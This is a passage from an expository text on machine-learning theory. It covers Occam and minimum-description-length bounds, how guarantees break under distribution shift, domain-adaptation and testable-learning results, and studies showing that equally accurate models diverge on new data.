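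Zhu and colleagues' bounds also hold only if the problems the model is used on come from the training distribution. If someone has labelled problems from another source and didn't use them to choose the model, the code length drops out of the formula and only a Hoeffding margin remains. Compression then contributes nothing to the certificate, which is an ordinary held-out test.

Unusually, the theorem that Qiu and colleagues use doesn't require the pieces of text to be independent, but it covers only the contexts that occurred in the training text. One could stop that text at each character and draw another possible next character from its source. The theorem bounds the model's average loss on these alternatives, but not its loss on a document from somewhere else.

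A short description doesn't help with the red pixel either. Suppose the code for "cat" is 1,000 bits long and the code for "cat XOR pixel" is 20 bits longer. After 10,000 red-pixel photographs without an error, the Occam bound is 7.0% for "cat" and 7.1% for "cat XOR pixel". Both bounds are valid at the first shelter, but you can't tell from them which hypothesis fails at the second.

### When the shortest description is the wrong one

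Even when the distribution stays the same, the hypothesis with the shortest description can generalize badly. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle recommends the hypothesis that gives the shortest total code for the hypothesis and the data together. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. Its oldest form is the *two-part code*. One part describes the hypothesis, and the other lists the training examples it gets wrong, so that someone who has the inputs can recover every label.

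Suppose a hypothesis with a 100-bit code makes 200 errors on 1,000 labelled examples. There are about 2^717 ways to choose 200 examples from 1,000, so listing the errors takes 717 bits, and the total description is 817 bits. Another hypothesis has a 500-bit code but makes only 50 errors, which take 282 bits to list, so its total is 782 bits. MDL selects the second hypothesis because its total is smaller. It would reject a hypothesis that stores every label, which takes 1,000 bits, so the method seems to guard against memorization.

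This protection can fail. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that two-part MDL can keep choosing a poor hypothesis however much data it receives. If the best available hypothesis has a true error of μ, then MDL can settle at any error between μ and half of *H*(μ), where

*H*(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

is roughly the number of bits per example needed to list the errors of a hypothesis that gets a share μ of labels wrong. For μ = 20%, *H*(μ) is 0.722, so MDL can settle at any error up to about 36%. This is the largest gap that their theorem allows.

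The construction uses one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones. A fair coin decides each label. The good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. Making 70% of the examples hard and 30% easy gives each bad classifier an error of 35%. It is right on every easy example, but its prediction on a hard one is in effect an independent coin flip, so it is wrong half the time.

In a sample of 10,000, about 7,000 examples are hard. Any given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−7,000). But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, and one of roughly the first 2^7,000 probably gets every hard example right by luck. That classifier fits the sample perfectly, and its position in the list takes about 7,000 bits to write down.

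| | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 20% | 35% |
| Errors on 10,000 training examples | about 2,000 | 0 |
| Bits to name the classifier | 1 | about 7,000 |
| Bits to list its errors | about 7,210 | 0 |
| Total description length | about 7,210 | about 7,000 |
| Occam bound on true error | 21% | 49% |

MDL picks the bad classifier because its total is about 210 bits shorter. More data doesn't help. With a million examples, MDL picks a different bad classifier that happens to fit the larger sample well. Its total is about 700,000 bits, compared with about 722,000 for the better classifier, but it gets 35% of fresh examples wrong.

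A learner that minimizes the Occam bound chooses the good classifier from the same data. The two methods use the same code lengths but combine them with the errors differently. MDL counts a bit that names a classifier the same as a bit that lists its errors, so 0.70 bits per example beats 0.72. The Occam bound adds a margin to the training error for how misleading the fit could be, given how many classifiers the learner had to choose from. With 2^7,000 classifiers, or 0.70 bits per example, the margin is 49 points, so the perfect fit is almost no evidence that the classifier generalizes. The good classifier's margin is 1.4 points and shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. Grünwald and Langford prove that minimizing a version of this bound, with a confidence level that rises slowly with the sample size, leads to the lowest error in the class for any distribution and any set of nonzero weights.

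For MDL to fail this way, the class must have infinite VC dimension, and the *k*th classifier's code must take only about log₂ *k* bits. If the code takes twice as many, the argument no longer works when the best classifier's error is 20%, but it still works when that error is 5%, and MDL could then settle at an error near 7%. The labels must also violate the two-part code's assumption that they are the best classifier's answers plus random noise unrelated to the input. When that assumption is true, MDL finds the best classifier under very general conditions. Grünwald and Langford argue that the assumption is usually false in practice, because people rarely know how the noise in their data arises. They also show that Bayesian methods with the same assumption fail in the same way, even when the good classifier starts with nearly all of the prior weight.

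Newer forms of MDL use more refined codes, and some modified versions provably avoid the problem. Grünwald and Langford's proof covers only classifiers whose output is 0 or 1. They suspect that networks that output probabilities can fail in similar ways, but they don't prove it.

### Do these results justify Occam's razor?

Blumer and colleagues presented their 1987 bound as support for Occam's razor, writing that simple hypotheses that fit the data will probably predict future observations well. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that the proof uses only the number of hypotheses under consideration. A learner that considers the million most complex hypotheses gets the same guarantee as one that considers the million simplest, provided that one of its hypotheses fits the data. Herrmann called the learner that considers the complex hypotheses an "Anti-Occam" algorithm.

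Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that an algorithm that chooses the most complex hypotheses is usually impossible to define, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long and there may be no most complex ones. They also think Herrmann overlooked a practical advantage of starting with short descriptions. A learner has to consider a set of hypotheses that contains the true rule or something close to it. Since no description is shorter than zero bits, the learner can start with the shortest ones and raise the limit until the set includes the truth, without knowing anything else about the problem. Somebody who picks a million hypotheses in another way needs some reason to expect a good one among them.

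But Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept Herrmann's main conclusion. Any small set of hypotheses fixed in advance gives the same guarantee, so the theorems don't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They note that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already made this point in 1978, in work that Blumer and colleagues built on. They regard the philosophical remarks in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose". They think the value of description length is practical, because it gives learners a convenient order in which to search.

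Sterkenburg defends a limited version of Occam's razor that applies to classes of hypotheses, not to individual ones. He counts a class as simple if its VC dimension is low, however long the descriptions of its hypotheses are. The class of sine curves might seem simple because it has only one adjustable number, the frequency, but its VC dimension is infinite. He argues that because the generalization guarantees for a class improve as its VC dimension falls, someone who wants a good guarantee has a reason to express their assumptions as a simple class when possible. They still need knowledge of the problem to judge whether that class contains a good rule.

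The dependence on language is harder to avoid for individual hypotheses. The Occam bound holds for any code that the designer fixes before seeing the data. A designer could give a contorted rule a 1-bit code and "always answer cat" a million-bit code, and the bound would still be valid. The 80-bit adaptor is a practical example, since it is short only in a language that includes the 8 billion weights of Llama Guard. In a language without them, the code for the same judge might run to billions of bits. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificate measures the complexity of the adaptation relative to the base model, not the complexity of the whole judge.

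Short codes are nevertheless scarce in every language, because at most 2^*k* hypotheses can have a code of *k* bits. A good fit from a hypothesis with a short code is therefore hard to explain as luck, just as a perfect fit from one of 1,000 rules written down in advance would be. This reasoning supports trusting a short description under D, and it applies just as much if the short codes belong to strange hypotheses. Whether any hypothesis with a short code will fit depends on how well the language suits the world. Keinath-Esmail and Louis, like Wilson, think neural networks succeed because of such a match, and they consider it an open question why the data people care about is so simple.

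### A guarantee without a fixed distribution

One guarantee based on code length doesn't assume that the data are i.i.d., or even that they come from a probability distribution. It applies to a learner that predicts one label at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. The learner starts by giving each hypothesis the weight 2^(−*L*). For each new input, it adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses behind each label and predicts the label with the larger total. Once it sees the correct label, it permanently drops every hypothesis that predicted the wrong one.

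Whenever the learner makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong answer, and the learner drops them. The total weight was at most 1 at the start, so after *M* mistakes it is at most 2^(−*M*). If the true rule is in the class and has a *k*-bit code, it is never wrong, so its weight of 2^(−*k*) always remains. Therefore 2^(−*k*) ≤ 2^(−*M*), so *M* ≤ *k*. The learner makes at most *k* mistakes on any sequence of inputs, however long, even if an opponent chooses the sequence.

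One of Grünwald and Langford's proofs contains the core of this argument. Each mistake adds at least one bit to a total that cannot exceed the length of the true rule's code. If no rule is perfect and the best one gets 20% of the labels wrong, their version guarantees only that the learner is wrong on at most about 72% of predictions, a weaker guarantee than tossing a coin would give. Other voting schemes handle noise much better, but the limit of *k* mistakes requires a perfect rule.

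*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes this idea to its limit by using every possible computer program as a hypothesis. If any program can produce the correct answers, the number of mistakes is at most about the length of the shortest one. No computer can carry out the full method, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. The choice of programming language also matters, but translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, so defenders argue that the choice becomes unimportant in the long run. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite the philosopher Sven Neth's objection that this defence relies on the ideal method, while anyone who needs actual predictions has to use a computable approximation. A separate objection, that some of the programs could be malign, concerns what the programs compute and not their length.

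For large models, a limit of *k* mistakes can be too high to be useful. If the only accurate rule needed all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each, the guarantee would allow 128 billion mistakes. The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. Suppose there are 20 unusual kinds of lighting, each of which may or may not reverse the correct label. That gives 2^20 possible rules, each with a 20-bit code. If the first shelter has only ordinary lighting, all the rules agree there, so a million correct predictions eliminate none of them. At a second shelter with all 20 kinds of lighting, the learner may make 20 mistakes, one the first time it encounters each kind.

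The limit of 20 also depends on someone at the second shelter supplying the correct label after each prediction. If nobody does, the learner never drops a hypothesis and can repeat the same mistakes on every photograph.

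## What happens to the guarantee when the inputs change?

In the proof of the finite-class bound, a hypothesis is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of fresh inputs. A bad hypothesis then gets each training example right with probability below 1 − ε, but this follows only because the training examples and the fresh inputs come from the same distribution, D. If the deployment inputs come from a different distribution, D′, a hypothesis could have error above ε under D′ but zero error under D, and no number of training examples would reveal the problem.

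The other proofs rely on the same premise. Hoeffding's inequality treats each test photograph as a coin toss, where the chance of an error depends on the distribution that supplied the photographs. The VC argument pools two samples and splits them again at random, which works only if the samples are interchangeable. The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds change how the designer divides the allowed chance of failure, but they keep the same premise.

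### A rare kind of input that becomes common

Suppose one kind of input makes up 1 in 100,000 training cases and 1 in 10 deployment cases. A model gets every input of that kind wrong and everything else right, so its true error is 0.001% under D and 10% under D′. A test on 10,000 held-out examples from D has a 90% chance of containing no input of the rare kind. If it contains none, the model gets a perfect score, and the zero-error rule certifies an error of at most 0.03% under D. That bound is correct, but the error under D′ is more than 300 times as high.

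Aaronson and colleagues measure this kind of change with the *weight ratio*, ρ. This is the smallest ratio between a set's share of training cases and its share of deployment cases, among all sets of inputs that make up at least a share ε of deployment cases. A hypothesis with an error of at least ε under D′ must therefore have an error of at least ερ under D, so the earlier proofs still work with ερ in place of ε.

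The table applies this to the example, assuming the ordinary inputs keep their relative proportions. It uses the finite-class formula for a perfect fit, with 2^100 hypotheses and 95% confidence.

| Highest error allowed under D′ | Weight ratio | Error to certify under D | Training examples needed | Examples needed if D′ = D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 11% | 650 | 360 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.001% | 7.2 million | 720 |
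| 5% | 0.0001 | 0.0005% | 14.5 million | 1,450 |

The first row requires few examples because a model that fails only on the rare kind has an error of 10%, which is within the limit. To guarantee an error of 10% or less, the learner needs enough examples to detect the rare kind. If the rare kind never occurs in training, the weight ratio is zero and the formula gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. Aaronson and colleagues think most of the changes people care about in practice are like this.

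When the distributions do overlap, a classical remedy is *importance weighting*, which weights each training example by the ratio of its kind's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. Here, each rare example has a weight of 10,000 and each ordinary one about 0.9. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that these estimates are right on average in large samples but vary a lot. With 100,000 labelled examples, the sample contains one rare example on average. The model's estimated error is 0% if there are none, 10% if there is one and 20% if there are two. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 10 million labelled examples.

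### Two tasks that look the same

Suppose a hospital trains a model on X-rays of adults and then uses it on children, and a certain faint line appears only in children's X-rays. The line could be a normal part of a growing bone or a fracture. The adult X-rays and their labels would be the same in either case, so the learner would return the same model.

That model's answer for any X-ray with the line is wrong in one of the two worlds. If such X-rays make up a share *q* of deployment cases, the model's errors on them in the two worlds add up to *q*, so in at least one world its error is *q*/2 or more. If every deployment X-ray has the line, the error in that world is at least 50%. Giving the learner unlabelled X-rays of children doesn't help, because those also look the same in both worlds. A learner that makes random choices does no better, because its average errors still add up to *q*.

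This is the no-free-lunch argument, restricted to inputs that never occur in training. It applies to every learner that has only this data, but a radiologist could quickly settle the question using knowledge of how bones grow.

Researchers often justify using a model in a new setting by assuming *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Both of the hospital's possible worlds satisfy this assumption, even though it sounds strong. No X-ray with the line occurs in the training data, so the labels these X-rays get later can't contradict any earlier label.

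### The discrepancy bound

*Domain adaptation* is the study of learners that have labelled examples from one source and must do well on a second, from which they usually have only unlabelled inputs. Its best-known guarantee goes back to *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006). *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a convenient later form.

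The proof compares the learned hypothesis, *h*, with another hypothesis in the class, *f*. Whenever *h* errs on a deployment input, either it disagrees with *f* or *f* errs too. So the error of *h* under D′ is at most the rate at which *h* and *f* disagree there, plus the error of *f*. The *discrepancy* is the largest amount, over every *f* in the class, by which the rate of disagreement with *h* is higher under D′ than under D. Finally, when *h* and *f* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under D is at most the sum of their errors there. Putting these steps together for the best choice of *f* gives

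Error of *h* under D′ ≤ error of *h* under D + discrepancy + λ

where λ is the lowest total, for any single hypothesis in the class, of its error under D and its error under D′.

Held-out examples are enough to estimate the first term. The discrepancy needs no labels because it depends only on whether two hypotheses give the same answer. The number of inputs needed to estimate it depends on the VC dimension. Stavropoulos notes that the computation can still be intractable, even for simple classes. The last term, λ, includes an error under D′, so estimating it requires correct labels for inputs from D′.

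*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that shows how much the guarantee depends on λ. In a version with round numbers, the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each hypothesis outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 from there up. The training inputs are the odd numbers, all labeled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even numbers. The learner returns "always 0", which fits the training data perfectly. The discrepancy is only 0.2%, because almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers fall below any threshold.

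If the even numbers are also labeled 0, λ is zero and the bound is 0.2%. If they are labeled 1, λ is 99.8% and the bound is 100%, which is the hypothesis's actual error. Covariate shift holds either way, because no number occurs in both sets. The learner's data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on those data can determine λ.

Most later bounds share this limitation. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

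The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If a class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel", the two agree on every red-pixel photograph and disagree on every yellow-pixel one. At a shelter with a yellow camera, the discrepancy for "cat" is therefore 100%, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 100% even though "cat" makes no mistakes there.

### Are both conditions necessary?

Ben-David and colleagues proved that, in general, no learner can avoid one of these terms by using the unlabelled deployment inputs to choose its hypothesis. They allowed the learner any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and they assumed covariate shift.

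One of their theorems covers problems where the discrepancy is small but λ has no limit, and it applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The other covers problems where λ is small but the two sets of inputs are far apart, and it applies to classes that contain a nested series of hypotheses, as threshold rules do. In both cases, for every learner there is a task on which it has at least a 50% chance of returning a hypothesis with an error of 50% or more. If λ and the discrepancy (measured over every pair of hypotheses in the class) are both small, the 2006 result guarantees success, and assuming covariate shift adds nothing to that guarantee.

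The proof for distant inputs also shows a danger in reweighting. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those between 97 and 99 are labeled 0, and the rest are labeled 1. All the deployment inputs lie between 99 and 100. The threshold with the lowest training error is 97, so a plain learner answers 0 for every deployment input. A learner that reweights its examples to resemble the deployment inputs keeps only the examples above 99, moves the threshold to 100 and answers 1.

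| Correct label in deployment | Error of plain learner | Error of reweighting learner | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1% |

Ben-David and colleagues make both rows consistent with covariate shift by interleaving the training and deployment inputs above 99, like the odd and even numbers. The learner then cannot tell whether reweighting will help or hurt.

Interleaved labels like these look contrived, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice for people, animals and machines. But the covariate shift assumption is weak even in ordinary cases. When possible inputs far outnumber examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption.

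In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the difficulty remains under much stronger assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect rule for the deployment task. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the number of labelled examples needed returns to the usual VC figure.

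### The sparsity theorem

The discrepancy accounts for every difference between D and D′ that any hypothesis in the class could detect, but Aaronson and colleagues consider only those that affect the learned hypothesis or the correct rule.

Suppose each input has *n* features, and the correct rule and every hypothesis the learner considers each depend on at most *k* of them. For each hypothesis, let *A* be the set of features that it or the correct rule uses. With enough training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits them perfectly has error at most ε under D and under any D′ in which the features in *A* have the same joint distribution. This means each combination of their values must be as common under D′ as under D, not just each value separately. The other features can change in any way.

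Whether the hypothesis and the correct rule disagree on an input depends only on the features in *A*, so they disagree equally often under D and D′. The ordinary VC bound on how often they disagree under D therefore also holds under D′.

Searching for the right features takes surprisingly few extra examples. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and *k* = 3, there are about 43 billion possible rules, and the finite-class formula gives a sample size of about 2,750 for 1% error at 95% confidence. With a million features, the sample size rises to about 4,800.

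The training and new inputs must have the same distribution over the features the learned hypothesis uses, as well as those the correct rule uses. "Cat XOR pixel" uses the pixel, so its guarantee covers only cameras that produce the same pixel colours as the first shelter's. The guarantee for "cat" holds for any pixel colour, as long as the features that identify the animal stay the same.

To apply the theorem to a real model, we therefore need to know which features the model uses. That is easy for a rule with three features, but an image network may use every pixel, in which case *A* is the whole image and the condition becomes D′ = D. We also need to know which features the correct rule uses, and the training data may not show this. If every training X-ray came from an adult, we cannot tell from the labels whether the right answer depends on age.

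The verifier can measure the joint distribution from unlabelled inputs, but only when *A* is small, since 60 yes-or-no features have about 10^18 combinations. It also has to assume that the same rule is correct in both settings.

Aaronson and colleagues relax some of these conditions. If the features in *A* only roughly match, with a weight ratio of *r*, then *r*ε replaces ε in the sample-size formula. If no hypothesis is perfect, the bound on error under D′ becomes (opt + λ)/*r* + ε, where opt is the lowest error in the class under D. If opt is 2%, λ is 5% and *r* is 0.5, the bound is 14% plus ε. This bound also depends on λ, which can't be measured. Another version covers rules that depend on a few combinations of features instead of a few raw ones, which suits networks better because their first layer mixes the inputs. The number of examples this version needs grows with *n* rather than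 log *n*.

They also trained sparse models on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns each model used. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

| Columns used | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
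| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last four models perform almost equally well in California, but in Texas the densest is more than nine points worse than the one with 102 columns. Aaronson and colleagues state that this does not verify the theorem's condition, because they compared the states one column at a time, not jointly, and they don't know which features the correct rule uses.

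### Learners that can decline

A learner has an easier task if it is allowed to refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and then either accepts and returns a classifier or declines. This *TDS learner* must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

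- *Soundness*: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε under D′.
- *Completeness*: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The definition needs completeness to rule out a learner that always declines, and soundness to rule out one that always accepts. It assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but the basic version assumes that some rule in the class is correct in both training and deployment, so that λ is zero. The efficient algorithms also need the training inputs to follow a known, regular distribution, such as the normal distribution.

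To picture one of their algorithms in two dimensions, suppose the training inputs are points scattered evenly in all directions around a centre, and the correct rule assigns a different label to each side of a straight line through that centre.

1. The learner uses the labelled examples to locate the line to within one degree either way.
2. All lines in that range give the same answers, except in two wedges on opposite sides of the centre, each two degrees wide.
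3. The learner counts how many unlabelled deployment inputs fall in the wedges.
4. If the share is below a limit, say 2%, it accepts. Otherwise it declines.

Under the training distribution, the wedges contain 4/360 of the inputs, or 1.1%, so the learner accepts when the inputs have not changed. Suppose 1.5% of 10,000 deployment inputs fall in the wedges. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the wedges contain at most 2.7% of D′. Every remaining candidate agrees with the correct line outside the wedges, so the classifier's error under D′ is also at most 2.7%. This bound requires no labels for the deployment inputs. If a third of the deployment inputs lie close to the line, the learner declines.

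Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to single inputs in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. Their learner guarantees an answer only when all the hypotheses in the class that fit the training data agree on it. If the class contains the correct rule, every guaranteed answer is right, wherever the input came from. But if the class can fit any labels, as large networks can, the hypotheses that fit the training data would disagree about every input outside the training set, so the learner would guarantee answers only for the inputs it was trained on.

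For more complicated classes, Klivans and colleagues compare *moments*, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. If the deployment inputs' moments are close to those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. Two polynomials that are close in training therefore stay close in deployment. The correct rule isn't a polynomial, so the method also requires two polynomials, one above the rule everywhere and one below it, that are close together on training inputs.

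The classes below are some of those with known algorithms, and *d* is the number of coordinates in each input. "Agnostic" algorithms don't need a perfect rule.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Version | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundaries through the centre | log-concave (including normal) | agnostic | polynomial in *d* and 1/ε |
| All flat boundaries | normal | perfect rule exists | *d*^O(log(1/ε)) |
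| All flat boundaries | normal, or uniform on bits | agnostic | about *d*^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with *s* nodes | uniform on bits | agnostic | *d*^O(log(*s*/ε)) |

If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, 100 coordinates and an ε of 10% give about 40,000 steps in the second row and 10^200 in the third.

### Lower bounds

Some classes of rules are much harder to learn with this guarantee than without it. A rule is *monotone* if raising a coordinate never turns its answer from yes to no. Klivans and colleagues prove that a TDS learner for monotone rules on *d* bits needs at least 2^(0.04*d*) training or deployment examples once *d* is large enough, even when a perfect rule exists. At *d* = 1,000, that expression is about a trillion. Ordinary learning takes time that grows exponentially only in about the square root of *d*. The same gap exists for rules that test whether an input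 lies inside a particular convex shape.

Any TDS learner's error guarantee must also depend on λ. Suppose the deployment inputs have exactly the training distribution, but every label is reversed. Because the input distribution hasn't changed, completeness requires the learner to accept, and its classifier is then wrong on almost all deployment inputs. In this case λ is 100%. Klivans and colleagues call the case contrived, but smaller values of λ also matter. Their general theorem for the polynomial method allows an error of 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing once λ is above about 3%.

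### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The early algorithms covered only classification by fairly simple rules. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the method to neural networks that predict numbers. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units and training inputs of limited size, their algorithm runs in polynomial time under a further regularity condition. They still assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they prove that some limit on the size of the deployment labels is necessary. Without such a limit, a few enormous labels on rare inputs could make the average error arbitrarily large.

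The running time is much longer for deeper networks. For a broad class of networks with two hidden layers, 100 units in the first hidden layer and an ε of 0.1, it contains a factor of about 2^40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Completeness, as first defined, requires a learner to accept when the input distributions are identical, but lets it reject if they differ at all. In practice, they may never be identical. *Tolerant* TDS learners must also accept when the change is small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that such learners exist under a weaker condition on the enclosing polynomials. In one version, the error bound includes twice the tolerance, so a learner that tolerates a 5% change cannot certify an error below 10%.

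A company might prefer to reject individual inputs instead of a whole deployment. In *PQ learning*, a learner returns a classifier and a filter. The filter may reject at most a fraction ε of training inputs, and at most a fraction ε of deployment inputs may pass the filter and be misclassified. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for rejecting individual inputs yields one for rejecting whole deployments, and vice versa.

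A TDS learner can be turned into a filter because, when it declines, it has detected some difference between the training and deployment inputs. The construction uses that difference to divide the inputs into regions, then repeats the process within each region. The TDS learner eventually accepts in some regions, and its classifiers are used there. Other regions contain almost only deployment inputs, and the filter rejects those inputs. The rest contain almost only training inputs, so mistakes there hardly affect accuracy in deployment.

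The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, TDS learning of flat boundaries is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning logical formulas. Klivans and colleagues showed how to avoid this difficulty when the learner can, before seeing the deployment data, get the correct label for any input it chooses.

Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee. Earlier agnostic TDS learners aimed for an error of λ + opt + ε. If the distributions are identical and the best rule errs on 10% of inputs, λ is 20%, so the target is 30% plus ε. The new method looks for a classifier whose rate of disagreement with each *f* in the class on deployment inputs is no higher than *f*'s training error. Applied to the best shared hypothesis, this condition limits the classifier's deployment error to λ plus a small margin, or about 20% in the example. The learner can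 check the condition without deployment labels because it involves only training errors and disagreements.

The remaining term, λ, depends on the correct answers in the new setting, and a small labeled sample from that setting can replace the whole calculation. If the hospital labels 300 randomly chosen X-rays of children, Hoeffding's inequality gives the model's error on such X-rays to within 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, without any assumption about λ or the adult data.

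## How differently do equally accurate models behave in new conditions?

A hospital with no labelled X-rays of children cannot tell which of two equally accurate models will misread them, and the impossibility results show that no analysis of its other data would help. Those results don't establish how often ordinary training produces such pairs of models, or how differently the models behave in new conditions. To measure this, researchers repeat the same training many times, check that the resulting models score equally well on held-out data, and then test them on inputs from another source.

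### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently in new conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *L* days on average. Infections therefore grow at first at a rate of β − 1/*L*, and only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days. An infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.7 fits these counts, and so does a period of 10 days with β = 0.3. With the short period, each early case infects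 1.4 people, and about 4.5% of the population is infected at the peak. With the long period, each early case infects 3 people, and the peak is about 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of *L* from which the fitting procedure started.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one pre-trained starting point, varying the seed and how they drew the initial values for fine-tuning. (*Pre-training* is a long first stage of training on broad data, and *fine-tuning* is further training on a particular task.) They gave all the copies *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Most of the tests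 used ImageNet photographs with added distortions. Another, ObjectNet, has photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
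| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

If the ResNet-50 scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies should differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the distorted images.

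D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to, changing only the random seed between runs. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test measured how closely a model's treatment of each profession followed the share of women who work in it, and that correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the design.

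The medical results are similar but less clear-cut. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test, although only 287 images came from that camera. Another 15 models used health records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. These models covered three network designs with five seeds each, so they differed in more than the seed. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and spread out. In two models with the same design but different seeds, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients and times.

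### A misleading training set or an open choice

An older explanation for failures like these is that the wrong rule fits the training set best. D'Amour and colleagues take an example from skin cancer diagnosis, where doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous. One network relied heavily on the ink. The doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink. That rule fails if the software is meant to be used before a doctor has judged the lesion, and retraining on the same photographs doesn't fix it.

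Suppose rules that use only the lesion can reach 90% on held-out photographs, and rules that also use the ink can reach 95%. The training set is then misleading, because choosing the model with the best score means choosing one that uses the ink. If both kinds of rule can reach 95%, the training set leaves the choice open, and something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which kind the model learns. Hiding the ink lowers held-out accuracy by five points in the misleading case but doesn't change it in the open one. The kidney models seem to be an example of an open choice, because held-out performance was identical when D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps and trained again.

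Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a way to detect when data don't determine which rule a model learns. They train several models together and penalize any two that respond to the same small changes in an input. If the models still reach the same held-out accuracy, several different rules fit the data. When answering questions about pictures, three such models gave identical answers to most training and validation examples while relying on different parts of the picture.

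When retrained copies of a model behave very differently in new conditions, this is evidence that more than one rule fits the training data. Similar behaviour doesn't show that only one rule fits, because the learner's inductive bias may push every copy towards the same rule, and that rule may be wrong.

### Sentence-structure shortcuts in BERT

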